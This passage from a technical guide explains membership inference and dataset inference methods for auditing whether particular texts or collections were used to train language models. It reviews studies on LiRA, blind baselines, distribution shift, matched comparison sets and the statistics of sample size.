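$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{p_{\text{in}}(L(x))}{p_{\text{out}}(L(x))}$$

Suppose the reference models that trained on the text have an average loss of 2.80, those that did not have an average of 2.90, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.10. The audited model's loss is 2.78. This is 0.2 standard deviations below the average for training on the text and 1.2 below the average for not training on it. For bell curves of equal width, the ratio is

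$$\Lambda=\exp\!\left(\frac{1.2^2-0.2^2}{2}\right)=e^{0.7}\approx 2$$

A loss of 2.78 is thus about twice as likely if the model trained on the text. An auditor who had put the chance that it did at 10% would now raise it to about 18%.

The example is more favourable to the test than it may look, because the effect of training is as large as the random variation. If this were true of every text, the AUC would be 0.76, and the test would identify about 9% of members at a 1% FPR.

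In practice, an auditor may have the resources only for reference models that did not train on the text. An "offline" version of LiRA uses only these models and measures how unusual the audited model's loss on the text would be among theirs. Banaei and colleagues point out that with one reference model and the same assumed spread of losses for every text, offline LiRA ranks texts exactly as the simple reference score does.

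### LiRA on four thousand models

Duan and colleagues' results could mean either that their scores were too crude or that training leaves too little evidence for any score to detect. Deciding between these explanations required testing a strong attack on language models at a realistic scale. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) did so in an updated version of their 4,000-model study, *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*.

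The researchers trained models with the GPT-2 architecture, ranging from 10 million to about 1 billion parameters, on parts of C4, a public collection of web text. The largest training sets had over 50 million documents, while earlier studies of strong attacks had used fewer than 100,000. They drew each training set at random from a pool twice its size, so each document was used to train about half of the models. They had the advantages of an ideal auditor, including access to the audited model's architecture, training recipe and source of data.

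Adding reference models improved the attack, but by smaller and smaller amounts. With a 140-million-parameter target, AUC improved by 13.3% when the number of reference models trained on each text went from 1 to 8, and by only 0.2% when it went from 128 to 256. Hayes and colleagues used 128 reference models in total for most attacks, of which about 64 had trained on any given text and 64 had not.

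They then attacked models trained on a single pass over their data, with about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio that an influential study of training efficiency recommends. The AUC was 0.592 at 10 million parameters, 0.699 at 85 million, 0.689 at 302 million, 0.547 at 489 million, 0.654 at 604 million and 0.553 at 1 billion. LiRA was clearly better than guessing, but it never reached 0.7, and its AUC did not rise or fall steadily with model size. When Hayes and colleagues trained models of every size on the same 8.3 million documents, larger models were consistently easier to attack. Commercial models have far more parameters than any of these and train on far more text, and these differences may have opposite effects on the attack, so the AUCs can't be extrapolated to such models with any confidence.

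The attack's AUC rose sharply with repeated passes over the training data. For a 140-million-parameter model trained on about 7 million documents, it rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. With about 500,000 documents, it was 0.604 after one pass, 0.864 after two and nearly 1 after thirteen. Repetition raised the AUC even when the total amount of training was the same. For a smaller model, the AUC was 0.744 after two passes over half of a dataset and 0.620 after a single pass over the whole dataset.

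LiRA can therefore work on language models, and earlier attacks failed partly because their scores were crude. But under ordinary training conditions, even LiRA only weakly distinguished texts the model was trained on from texts it wasn't, and no outsider could afford to run it against a commercial model.

### Verdicts on the same text from different training runs

Verdicts on individual texts can also be unstable even when the AUC is stable. Hayes and colleagues trained 127 copies of a 302-million-parameter model on the same roughly 500,000 documents, varying only the random seed that set the order of the data. They attacked every copy with the same set of reference models. The AUC barely varied, averaging 0.752 with a standard deviation of 0.007.

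The verdicts on individual texts were much less consistent. With thresholds set for a 2% FPR, the attack's verdicts on 18.4% of members were statistically indistinguishable from coin tosses. About half of the copies led to the verdict "member" and half to "non-member", though all had trained on the text. For 39.8% of members, including the 18.4%, the split was roughly 72 to 28 or closer. Almost all non-members had stable verdicts, because the researchers had set the thresholds so that nearly all of them would be classified as non-members.

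A stricter threshold did not solve the problem. At a 0.1% FPR, about 15% of the correct accusations were on texts whose verdicts behaved like coin tosses. These accusations depended on the order in which the developer happened to shuffle the data, and an auditor who has only the developer's model can't tell which ones they are.

Post-training can also change which documents show the effect most clearly. Banaei and colleagues found that most of the average effect survived the official post-training recipe, but the correlation between each pair's effect before and after was only 0.32. For short posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, AUC against the twin fell from 0.962 to 0.745. A text that an auditor could detect in the base model may therefore no longer stand out in the released assistant.

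### Membership scores and extractability

Hayes and colleagues tested whether the 140-million-parameter model, after one pass over the data, could recite texts with high membership scores. They took the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores, of which 713 were members, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly.

The highest probability was about 0.0067, for a member. For most of the texts it was around 10⁻⁴⁴ or lower, too small for the passage ever to appear in practice, and the researchers saw no correlation between score and extractability. The model was small and trained for a single pass, so it had memorised little text, and the link may be stronger in models that memorise more. Still, a high membership score does not by itself show that a model can reproduce a text, so an auditor who wants to claim that has to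 test it separately.

### Scoring individual tokens

Tao and Shokri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Membership Inference for Granular Quantification of Memorization*, argue that one score for a whole text hides where the evidence lies. Their method, InfoRMIA, gives every token a score. It compares the model's probabilities with the average probabilities from reference models:

$$s_t=\log\frac{p_\theta(x_t)}{p(x_t)}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

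Here $p_\theta$ is the audited model's distribution over the next token and $p$ is the reference average. The first term is large if the audited model makes the actual token much more probable than the references do. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two distributions differ over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, and the audited model gives the actual one a probability of 0.6, while the references give it 0.3. The first term is log 2 ≈ 0.69, the second is about 0.18, and the score is about 0.88.

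Tao and Shokri applied this method to versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned on texts with the private details labelled. Scores for whole texts correlated only weakly with scores for the private tokens, and in the highest-scoring texts the models had mainly memorised words other than the private details. If the dispute concerns a telephone number in a message, an auditor should therefore look at the scores for the digits. The method needs complete token distributions from both the audited model and the reference models, so it cannot audit a service that returns only text.

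Another method, CAMIA, adapts membership inference to the way a language model generates text from its context. Brave's post *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs*, which describes work by its researchers and the National University of Singapore, reports that CAMIA nearly doubles the detection accuracy of earlier methods. On OLMo 2, those methods catch only 1% or 2% of members at a 1% FPR, so doubling that rate would still miss nearly all members.

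### When the auditor sees only text

When a service returns only text, an auditor can estimate probabilities by repeated sampling, as Yi and Li did, but the estimates are least accurate for the improbable tokens on which Min-K% depends. In the six-token example, a token with a log-probability of −0.5 turns up in about 61 of 100 samples, which gives a fair estimate. The token at −6.0 should appear about once in 400 samples, and there is a 78% chance that it won't appear in the first 100.

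Alternatively, the auditor can give the model the first half of a text, collect several continuations and measure how many words they share with the real second half. This doesn't require the model's probabilities, but a formulaic contract or news report will score well even if the model was never trained on it. The auditor can also show the model a passage among several paraphrases and ask which is the original. The model may choose the original only because it reads better than the paraphrases, so the auditor needs to repeat the test with texts by similar writers that are known not to be in the training data.

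### When the auditor has the weights

An auditor who has the model's weights can examine its internal computations. Most language models use attention, which computes, for each token, how much every earlier token contributes to its representation. Each layer has several attention "heads" that do this in parallel. Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026) hypothesise in *AttenMIA* that these contributions are more concentrated and more consistent between layers when a model processes text from its training data.

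One attack measures how similar each attention head's weightings are to those in the next layer, and how the focus of attention shifts from layer to layer. It also deletes tokens, replaces them or adds a prefix, and records how much the weightings change. A classifier trained on texts known to be in or out of the training data combines these measurements into one score. On OPT-6.7B, an open model, deleting seven tokens generally changed attention more for texts in the training data than for texts outside it.

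For Llama 2 13B, this classifier had an AUC of 0.996 and caught 87.9% of members at a 1% FPR. But the test set, WikiMIA, separates older Wikipedia text from newer text, and a classifier that uses many measurements can learn to recognise the date. When Duan and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia non-members in their Pythia test with articles created over three years after the training data, the AUC of the reference score rose from 0.58 to 0.80.

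Zaree and colleagues also compared attention with older scores on GitHub code and a Pythia model. They used the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when the scores of members and non-members have identical distributions and 1 when the distributions don't overlap. The best attention head reached 0.704, and the best older score reached 0.557. However, they picked that head from all the heads in the model, and the highest of many noisy values tends to look good by chance. Training the classifier also requires known members, which an outsider may not have.

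Other methods use gradients, which describe how each parameter would have to change to lower the loss on a text. The gradient may be smaller for a text the model has already trained on, because there may be less loss left to remove. Computing a gradient takes more computation than reading a probability and again requires the weights. Banaei and colleagues did not test attention or gradient scores, so their near-chance results do not rule out these methods. Such a score would be convincing only if it succeeded on randomly assigned documents like theirs.

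### Why the evidence is weak

*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) attributes the difficulty of detection to models seeing each text only a few times and to redundancy in the data. Duan and colleagues tested similar explanations on real models.

They first studied the effect of the amount of training data by attacking Pythia at successive points in its training, each time using members from the latest 100 training steps. AUC started near chance, rose quickly over the first few thousand steps and then generally declined as the model processed more text. They suggest that early in training, when the model has seen little data relative to its size, it tends to overfit, learning peculiarities of the training texts that do not help with other texts, and that as it sees more data, it relies increasingly on patterns that also help with new texts.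 They then attacked models that had made different numbers of passes over subsets of C4, and AUC rose steadily with the number of passes.

Overlap between documents also matters. When the researchers kept only non-members with at most 20% of their seven-word runs in the training data, the AUC of the loss score rose from 0.516 to 0.666 on Wikipedia and from 0.506 to 0.780 on biomedical papers. Some of that rise is artificial, because non-members chosen to be unlike the training data would probably have a higher loss anyway. Overlap also doesn't explain the differences between sources, since GitHub code had the highest reported average overlap but was the easiest source to test.

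The effect of training is also small compared with how much it varies. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the average gain from one exposure was similar for arXiv papers and Stack Exchange posts, at 0.0232 and 0.0251 nats per token. With thresholds set separately for each kind of text, comparing the model with its twin identified 5.5% of the papers and 52% of the posts at a 1% FPR. Gains varied much less among the posts, so a gain of the same size was easier to detect. About 90% of the tokens the researchers inserted came from arXiv papers, which may have increased the variation among papers.

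### Repetition, recency and fine-tuning

Repetition strengthens the evidence most reliably. Banaei and colleagues inserted arXiv papers up to 32 times, and the average effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.0232 nats per token for one copy to 0.7258 for 32. At a 1% FPR, the comparison with the twin detected 6% of papers inserted once, roughly 14% of those inserted twice, roughly 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times.

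An outsider should expect less from a handful of copies. Nik Khah found almost no relation between loss and the number of copies up to about a thousand, but the comparison was between two model families, neither of which could serve as a close reference for the other. Removing duplicates from a whole dataset may also change little on average. Hayes and colleagues report an AUC of 0.683 for C4 and 0.680 after removing about 4% of its documents as duplicates.

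Findings on recency are mixed. Hayes and colleagues found that documents from late in training tended to be easier to detect, as did longer documents and those with rarer words. Banaei and colleagues found almost no advantage for late documents in their finished model, and they worked out why by scoring documents at 24 points during training. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates had an average peak effect of 0.0843 nats per token, of which 21% remained at the end of training. Those inserted after update 20,000 peaked at only 0.0217, but 82% of that remained, so both groups ended at about 0.018.

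The explanation is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. In the OLMo 2 stage it fell steadily to zero, so late documents had less time to fade but also changed the parameters less. In Hayes and colleagues' standard set-up it fell only to a tenth of its peak, which may be why late documents still left a stronger trace there. An auditor who knows that a text entered training late also needs to know the learning rate before expecting a stronger trace.

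Fine-tuning comes at the end of training and often makes several passes over a small dataset. Duan and colleagues note that many of the earlier successful attacks on language models involved fine-tuning or other training with more than ten passes over the data. These results have little relevance to a web page used once in pre-training. They are more relevant to a company's customer messages or a set of benchmark answers that the developer used repeatedly in a final round of training.

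## Choosing texts to compare against

A membership score means little by itself. An auditor can't tell whether a Min-K% score of −5.0 is unusual for an article without scoring similar articles that the developer did not train on. The choice of those articles can determine the audit's conclusion. Many researchers have chosen badly, which made their methods look far better than they were.

### Exchangeable texts

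The comparison texts need to be exchangeable with the suspect text. This means that if the developer did not use the suspect text, it could have swapped places with any comparison text without changing the statistics. Its score would then be one more draw from the same pool, as in the earlier example with five non-members. With $N$ comparison texts, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of comparison texts that score at least as high}}{N+1}$$

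If a non-member is exchangeable with the comparison texts, it gets a p-value of 1% or less at most 1% of the time. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* notes that exchangeability is a weaker requirement than the usual assumption that all the texts are independent draws from one distribution.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* explains that the guarantee holds only if the comparison texts are genuine non-members and match the suspect text in source, format, length and anything else that affects the score. In practice, an auditor can only make a best effort to meet both conditions. The 1% error rate is also an average over all the comparison sets the auditor might have drawn, so the rate for an unlucky set can be higher.

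A distribution shift is a difference between members and non-members that exists regardless of what the model trained on. Suppose a model trained on no articles from either 2016 or 2024. Its average loss is 2.80 on the 2016 articles and 2.90 on the 2024 articles, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in each group. An auditor who uses the 2024 articles to set a threshold for a 1% FPR will flag any article with a loss below 2.67. About 9% of the 2016 articles fall below that threshold, so their true FPR is about nine times the stated one. Adding more 2024 articles would make the threshold more precise but would not correct this error.

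Zhang, Das and colleagues object that the score of one fixed text can vary between training runs, and even perfectly matched texts do not solve this problem. But a mismatch adds an error that can be much larger than the effect of training, and an auditor can often detect the mismatch.

### Texts published later

The easiest way to find texts that a developer cannot have used is to take ones published after the developer finished collecting data. WikiMIA, a widely used test set for membership inference, works this way. Its members come from Wikipedia event pages from before 2017, and its non-members from pages created after the start of 2023.

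Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to separate members from non-members without using a language model. They extracted the dates in each text and called it a member if the latest date was before 2023. This caught 52.3% of members at a 5% false positive rate, while the best published attack caught 43.2%. They then trained a simple classifier on the words in 80% of the texts and tested it on the rest, where it caught 94.7% of members.

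Such a classifier is a blind baseline, which predicts membership from the text without querying the model. If members and non-members were exchangeable, its AUC would be about 0.5. Das and colleagues built blind baselines for eight published test sets, and the baselines beat the best reported attack on every one.

| Test set | Measure | Best attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
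| BookMIA (book excerpts) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, February against March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg (whole books) | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

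In three rows the margin is under one percentage point, and for the last arXiv and Gutenberg sets the researchers had to build their own versions because the originals were not public. The small margins hardly matter, because if a blind baseline does as well as an attack, the attack's result is no evidence that it detects training texts. It may still detect some, but these test sets cannot establish that.

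Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) independently reached the same conclusion in *SoK*, a survey of the field. Their word-count classifier had an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA, about the same as Zaree and colleagues' attention method. The most informative words were years. On a set of paper abstracts, which rarely mention dates, the blind AUC was still 0.60 because newer abstracts used words such as "training" and "github" more often.

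Deleting the dates removes only part of the problem. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) reports that deleting years from WikiMIA lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.59 for Min-K%++, from 0.69 to 0.62 for the loss, and from 0.96 to 0.84 for the paper's own gradient-based method. The 0.84 is hard to interpret because the topics and wording of the two periods still differ.

A narrower time gap helps more. Meeus and colleagues compared papers from the last month of a model's training data with papers from the month after, much as economists study a welfare programme by comparing families just above and just below the income limit. The blind classifier's AUC was 0.534, compared with 0.69 for papers from a wider range of dates. The attacks they tested also performed close to chance.

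Even texts written a month apart can differ detectably. Das and colleagues found that papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain either "GPT-4", which OpenAI released in March, or a formatting marker for a conference with a March deadline. The auditor also has to know when data collection ended, which may be long before the model's release, and needs many texts from just before and after that date. More than 10,000 new papers appear on arXiv each month, but few publishers release enough crime novels for such a comparison.

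Researchers have kept using date splits. *FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2025) tested WikiMIA-24, an updated version of WikiMIA, and the blind baseline had an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.998 for the best attack. On WikiMIA-hard, another successor, the best attack beat the blind baseline by 0.640 to 0.577. In September 2026, *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* still used WikiMIA and a similar set from Stack Exchange, along with one made from random splits.

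### Texts from the same source

If an auditor knows where a developer got its data, they can collect texts from the same source that the developer missed. Researchers tried this with Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books. Their members were books in a known training set, and their non-members were books the library added later. To make both groups come from a similar period, they used only books first published between 1850 and 1910.

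However, the library had changed its standard preface in the meantime, and links that once ended in ".htm" now ended in ".html". Using such clues in the first 1,000 characters, Das and colleagues caught 55.1% of members at a 1% FPR. When they used only the text of the books, they still caught 16.6%. Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last tenth from every book, and their blind classifier still had an AUC of 0.89, partly because the later additions contained fewer old spellings such as "mediæval".

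Two groups can also match on average and still differ at the extremes. LAION-MI uses foreign captions translated into English as non-members, selected so that a classifier could not easily tell them from the members. The translation program never produced certain characters, such as the non-breaking space, so a caption that contained one had to be a member. Only 0.3% of members contained one, too few to affect an average. But by combining many rare character sequences, Das and colleagues caught over three times as many members as the best attack at a 1% false positive rate. An auditor who accuses only on the strongest evidence relies on the texts where such oddities matter most.

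### Texts that the developer held out

The best comparison texts are ones the developer set aside at random before training. The Pile comes with such a set, and Meeus and colleagues' blind classifier had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.55 on seven of its sources. They also ran 11 attacks on a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, using a lightly filtered version of six of these sources, and got AUCs between 0.47 and 0.54.

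Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026), in *WildTrace*, created random splits for post-training. They set aside 250 examples for each of four kinds of task, then trained Olmo 3 7B on more than 2.5 million others using supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The best of 12 attacks had an average AUC of 0.529, about the same as the best blind baselines. It did better on supervised fine-tuning data, reaching 0.618 on general questions. Post-training data can therefore be hard to detect when the collection is large and varied.

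A held-out set is suitable only if its texts were chosen at random. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested a method that compares a whole collection with texts the model has not seen. When they compared a benchmark's training questions with its test questions, ordinary differences between the two sets sometimes registered as evidence of training. Across all three methods they tested, only 201 of 335 audits gave the correct answer.

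Random splits also have a weakness, because many held-out texts share passages with the training data. Removing those texts breaks exchangeability, since it filters only the non-members. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a rare document that has two copies in the collection. If both copies land in the training set, deduplication removes one. If both land in the held-out set, both stay, because neither matches anything in the training set. Such documents then make up different shares of the members and non-members.

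The effect can be large. Meeus and colleagues' blind classifier had an AUC of 0.86 for GitHub code and 0.78 for biomedical papers on the texts left after Duan and colleagues' strict overlap filter. It did as well as the loss score on biomedical papers, so the filter could account for all of the improvement Duan and colleagues saw there. It reached only 0.58 on Wikipedia, less than the loss score, so some of the improvement there may be real.

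Duan and colleagues also made a milder version, which removes only non-members with more than 80% of their 13-word runs in the training data. The blind classifier stayed close to chance on that version except on GitHub code, where its AUC was 0.68. The unusually high scores reported for code may therefore come partly from filtering. The sound approach is to deduplicate the whole collection before splitting it at random, but an outside auditor can't do this because it has to happen before training.

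### What remains after a clean comparison

Wang and colleagues found a way to recover random splits from some finished models. Developers shuffle their training data and save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. A checkpoint has trained only on the data that came before it, and the shuffle alone decided which texts those were. The auditor uses that checkpoint, instead of the final model, to score texts from before and after it.

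They applied this to Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using a checkpoint from more than 95% of the way through the first pass over the data. Blind baselines had AUCs from 0.490 to 0.505, which confirmed that the groups were well matched. The six attacks had AUCs from 0.487 to 0.513, and none was significantly better than chance on any model. On OLMo 7B, the highest AUC was 0.521, also within the margin of error.

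The researchers used 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, so each AUC has an uncertainty of about ±0.025. A test of this size would usually miss an advantage as small as the one Banaei and colleagues measured for the loss, which had an AUC of 0.519. The attacks used no reference models, so the results do not conflict with the modest success of LiRA. They do suggest that an auditor with one model and no close reference has almost no chance of identifying an ordinary web page as pre-training data.

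Shi and colleagues instead built OLMo-Detect by matching texts. They took non-members from the same sources as OLMo 2's training data and removed any text that shared 20% or more of its 13-word sequences with that data. For sources where the developer had kept only texts above a quality score, they chose members just above the cut-off and non-members just below it. They then used an optimisation program to search for an equal number of members with similar word frequencies to the non-members and, where known, similar dates. The blind AUC was within 0.02 of 0.50 for each of nine kinds of data.

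The best method without labelled training examples was the old combination of loss and zlib, with an average AUC of 0.68. Much of that average came from curated maths problems. Among the eight more effective methods, the average AUC was 0.86 on curated maths and 0.59 on everything else. The subject matter didn't explain the gap, since the average was 0.61 for maths discussions on Stack Exchange and 0.57 for mathematical web pages. The number of copies didn't explain it either, since general web pages with nine copies each were harder to detect than one set of maths problems that averaged 1.5 copies.

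The maths result matters for contamination audits because the problems included GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school-level word problems. On Olmo 3, the five best methods separated GSM8K problems in the training data from held-out ones with AUCs between 0.95 and 1.00. Detection may therefore be feasible for some benchmarks even though it fails on ordinary web text.

Shi and colleagues also measured how much the matching mattered. They kept the same non-members but picked members at random, so the two groups could differ in quality, date and vocabulary. The AUC of every method they compared changed significantly on at least three of the seven kinds of data, in one case by 0.42. On mathematical web pages, dropping the matching raised the AUC of the loss by 0.29 but lowered that of loss and zlib by 0.31. A poor comparison can therefore hide training or suggest training that didn't happen.

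### Why the two benchmarks differ

CheckMIABench finds that the attacks perform at chance, while OLMo-Detect reports an average AUC of 0.68 for the best one. Part of the gap comes from the choice of data. CheckMIABench tested only pre-training data and pooled all its sources. OLMo-Detect averaged over three training stages, two of which included the easily detected maths problems. On pre-training data alone, its best method averaged 0.61 and the typical method 0.55. OLMo-Detect also tested models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the average AUC rose from 0.56 for the smallest to 0.61 for the largest.

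The two studies also handled overlap differently. Wang and colleagues used training data that the developers had deduplicated before shuffling, so deduplication affected members and non-members alike, and they filtered neither group afterwards. Shi and colleagues filtered only the non-members, removing those that shared many passages with the training data, but kept members that had near copies elsewhere in it. They then matched the groups on vocabulary, and the blind classifier found no remaining difference. But a classifier given only the words in a text can't measure how often similar passages occur in trillions of other tokens. Some of the advantage may therefore come from those other passages rather than from training on the text itself.

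The designs don't show exactly how much each cause contributes to the gap. Measuring that would require running the same attacks on the same models, with and without the overlap filter, on the same kinds of text. CheckMIABench is the closer guide for a dispute over an ordinary web page, because it covers ordinary pre-training data and only chance decided which texts were members. OLMo-Detect is more useful for benchmark questions and other curated data, if the auditor can find equally well-matched non-members.

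### Reweighting the comparison texts

Without well-matched texts, an auditor can try to correct for the mismatch. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem like a medical study without random assignment. Patients who chose a treatment may differ from those who did not, so researchers give more weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. Here, the treatment is inclusion in the training data and the outcome is the membership score.

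The method puts the blind classifier to use. For each text $x$, the classifier estimates the probability $\pi(x)$ that the text is a member, judging only by features such as its words. Each non-member then gets the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{\pi(x)}{1-\pi(x)}$$

Suppose an auditor has 100 members, of which 80 are in an old style and 20 in a new one, and 100 non-members with the proportions reversed. A text in the old style has an 80% chance of being a member, so each old-style non-member gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each new-style non-member gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If the test flags 5 of the 20 old-style non-members and none of the others, the uncorrected false positive rate is 5/100 = 5%. After weighting, it is (5 × 4)/100 = 20%, the rate to expect for non-members with the same mix of styles as the members.

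Even and colleagues tested this on a small Pythia model fine-tuned on titles of White House statements from the Biden administration. When they used titles from the second Trump administration as non-members, the uncorrected AUC was above 0.95. The correction lowered it to about 0.6, close to the result with randomly held-out Biden-era titles as non-members.

The correction depends on several assumptions:

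- Every kind of text among the members must also occur among the non-members. If all the members mention 2016 and no non-member does, no weighting can make up for it. If only a few non-members resemble the members, those few get enormous weights and the estimate becomes unstable.
- Among texts with the same measured features, membership must be as good as random. Word counts, for instance, may miss a difference in how widely people quoted the texts.
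- Including or excluding one text must have little effect on the model's scores for the others.
- The classifier must estimate the probabilities accurately. In a simulation with a true AUC of 0.561, the uncorrected figure was 0.669. Weights based on the true probabilities gave 0.562, but weights that the researchers had to estimate gave 0.595, so about a third of the error remained.

The method corrects error rates for a group of texts. It cannot establish whether one particular article was in the training data.

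Eichler, Champeil and colleagues (*Nob-MIAs*, 2024) discard texts instead of reweighting them. They stop when the two groups have similar word sequences or a classifier can no longer separate them. Attacks on the resulting sets had AUCs comparable to those on random splits. Meeus and colleagues caution that such methods may leave unknown biases in place or introduce new ones.

### Running a blind baseline first

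Before querying the model, an auditor should test the comparison texts by training classifiers to tell them from the suspect texts. This works if there are at least a few hundred of each, and it does not require texts known to be in the training data. For a single disputed article, similar articles from the same publisher and period can stand in for the suspect group.

1. Collect comparison texts from the same source, period and format as the suspect texts, and process both groups with the same software. Apply any length limit or overlap filter to both.
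2. Train several blind classifiers on part of the texts and test them on the rest. They should cover dates, word counts and rare character sequences. Keep each author's texts together in either the training part or the test part, so that a classifier can't succeed by recognising names. Das and colleagues' AUC on BookMIA fell from 0.914 to 0.803 when they did this.
3. Measure the result at the FPR that the audit will use, as well as by AUC, since a few odd texts can produce all the strongest accusations.
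4. If the classifiers perform at chance, go on to the membership test. As Meeus and colleagues stress, a simple classifier's failure does not prove that the groups match, so record how each group was collected as well.
5. If a classifier succeeds, find out which features it used. When the cause is a template or a date, choose new comparison texts without that difference and run new classifiers on them. Deleting the telltale words is not enough, as the WikiMIA experiment showed.
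6. If a moderate difference remains and the groups overlap, reweight the comparison texts and report the results with and without the correction. The membership test should also beat the best blind baseline by more than the margin of error, although a better blind classifier might still close the gap.
7. If a blind classifier separates the groups almost perfectly, do not use these texts for a membership test. Look for others, or use a method that doesn't need them.

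## Testing a whole collection of texts

Rights holders often want to know whether an archive, rather than a single article, was used to train a model. Dataset inference compares the model's behavior on the suspect collection with its behavior on a similar collection that the developer cannot have used. A collection is easier to test than a single text, because a difference too small to reveal anything about one text can become clear when averaged over many.

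### How dataset inference works

*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) took the idea from earlier work on classifiers and adapted it to language models. The auditor needs token probabilities and proceeds as follows.

1. Run every text in both collections through the model and compute many membership scores for each. Maini and colleagues used 52, including the loss, Min-K%, the zlib ratio and comparisons with altered copies and reference models.
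2. Divide each collection at random into halves A and B.
3. On half A, fit a linear regression that uses the scores to predict whether a text is suspect (labelled 0) or unseen (labelled 1). This gives each score a weight.
4. Use those weights to calculate one combined score for each text in half B.
5. Test whether the suspect texts in half B have a lower average than the unseen ones. The test, a t-test, compares the difference between the averages with the variation among the texts.

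With 52 scores, the regression will always find some combination that separates the texts in half A, even if only by chance, but a chance pattern is unlikely to reappear in half B. Weighting the scores helps because no single score works on every kind of text. For example, scores based on altered copies had an AUC of 0.70 on philosophy papers and 0.32 on biomedical abstracts.

Maini and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models and 20 kinds of text from the Pile, using its held-out sets as the unseen texts. With 1,000 training texts and 1,000 held-out texts, the test gave a p-value of 0.01 or less for every kind of text on the largest model. When they compared two groups of held-out texts, no p-value was below 0.58.

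Part of this clean record comes from how they combined their results. They repeated the procedure with ten random divisions and merged the ten p-values into one:

$$p=1-\prod_{i=1}^{10}(1-p_i)$$

The combined p-value is never lower than the highest of the ten, so the auditor makes an accusation only if every division indicates training. This rule makes false positives rare and explains why most of the unseen groups had a combined value of almost exactly 1. The handling of outliers also mattered, because some alternatives the researchers tried gave held-out texts p-values as low as 0.03.

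### How many texts the test needs

Suppose the combined scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width. The gap between their averages, in standard deviations, is then

$$d=\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share of a bell curve into a number of standard deviations. For an AUC of 0.55, the gap is 1.414 × 0.1257 ≈ 0.18. If the auditor wants a 1% FPR and a 90% chance of detecting real training, the number of independent texts needed on each side is

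$$n=\frac{2\,(2.33+1.28)^2}{d^2}\approx 825$$

Here 2.33 is the cut-off for a 1% FPR and 1.28 is the extra margin needed for 90% detection. The number rises steeply as the score gets weaker:

| AUC for one text | Gap in standard deviations | Texts needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 200 |
| 0.55 | 0.18 | 825 |
| 0.53 | 0.11 | 2,300 |
| 0.52 | 0.07 | 5,200 |
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 20,700 |

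These numbers are for half B alone, and the auditor needs additional texts to learn the weights. If the developer used only half of the suspect collection, the average gap is half as large and the auditor needs four times as many texts, about 3,300 instead of 825.

Maini and colleagues often found p-values of 10⁻³⁰ or lower. With 1,000 texts on each side, p-values that low would require an AUC of about 0.64 for individual texts, which is higher than Duan and colleagues found with any single score on any source except code. The improvement may come from combining 52 scores or from a remaining difference between the two groups of texts.

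### False detections

A distribution shift can raise the FPR far above the level the auditor set. Suppose the developer trained on none of the texts, but the suspect texts score 0.18 standard deviations better because they are older or simpler. By the same arithmetic, with 825 texts on each side, the test will wrongly report training 90% of the time, rather than the intended 1%.

Even a shift of 0.07 standard deviations, equivalent to an AUC of 0.52, raises the FPR to 19%. Adding texts makes false accusations more likely, and with 5,200 on each side the same shift causes one 90% of the time. A blind baseline can easily miss such a shift, because with 825 test texts on each side its AUC has a margin of error of about ±0.03.

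Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, ran into this problem with 1,400 posts by one blogger. They shuffled the posts, fine-tuned a Pythia model on some of them, and used dataset inference to compare two other groups of posts that the model had not been trained on. A classifier could barely tell the two groups apart, with AUCs from 0.52 to 0.59. Dataset inference still gave a false positive in all five versions of the experiment, with p-values of 0.002 or less.

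Since the researchers had shuffled the posts, the two groups did not differ systematically. Zhao and colleagues attribute the result to each post having its own subject and vocabulary. The gap grew when they took more passages from each post, which suggests that the passages were not independent. Suppose each group has 825 passages, 25 from each of 33 posts, and scores for passages from the same post have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of each group's average score is then 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4 times what the t-test assumes, and a test with a nominal FPR of 1% has an actual FPR of about 10%.

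An auditor can reduce this error by averaging the scores within each post and keeping all of a post's passages in the same half. The sample size is then the number of posts. Similarly, a novelist with six books has a sample of only six, even though the books contain thousands of passages.

### When pooling works

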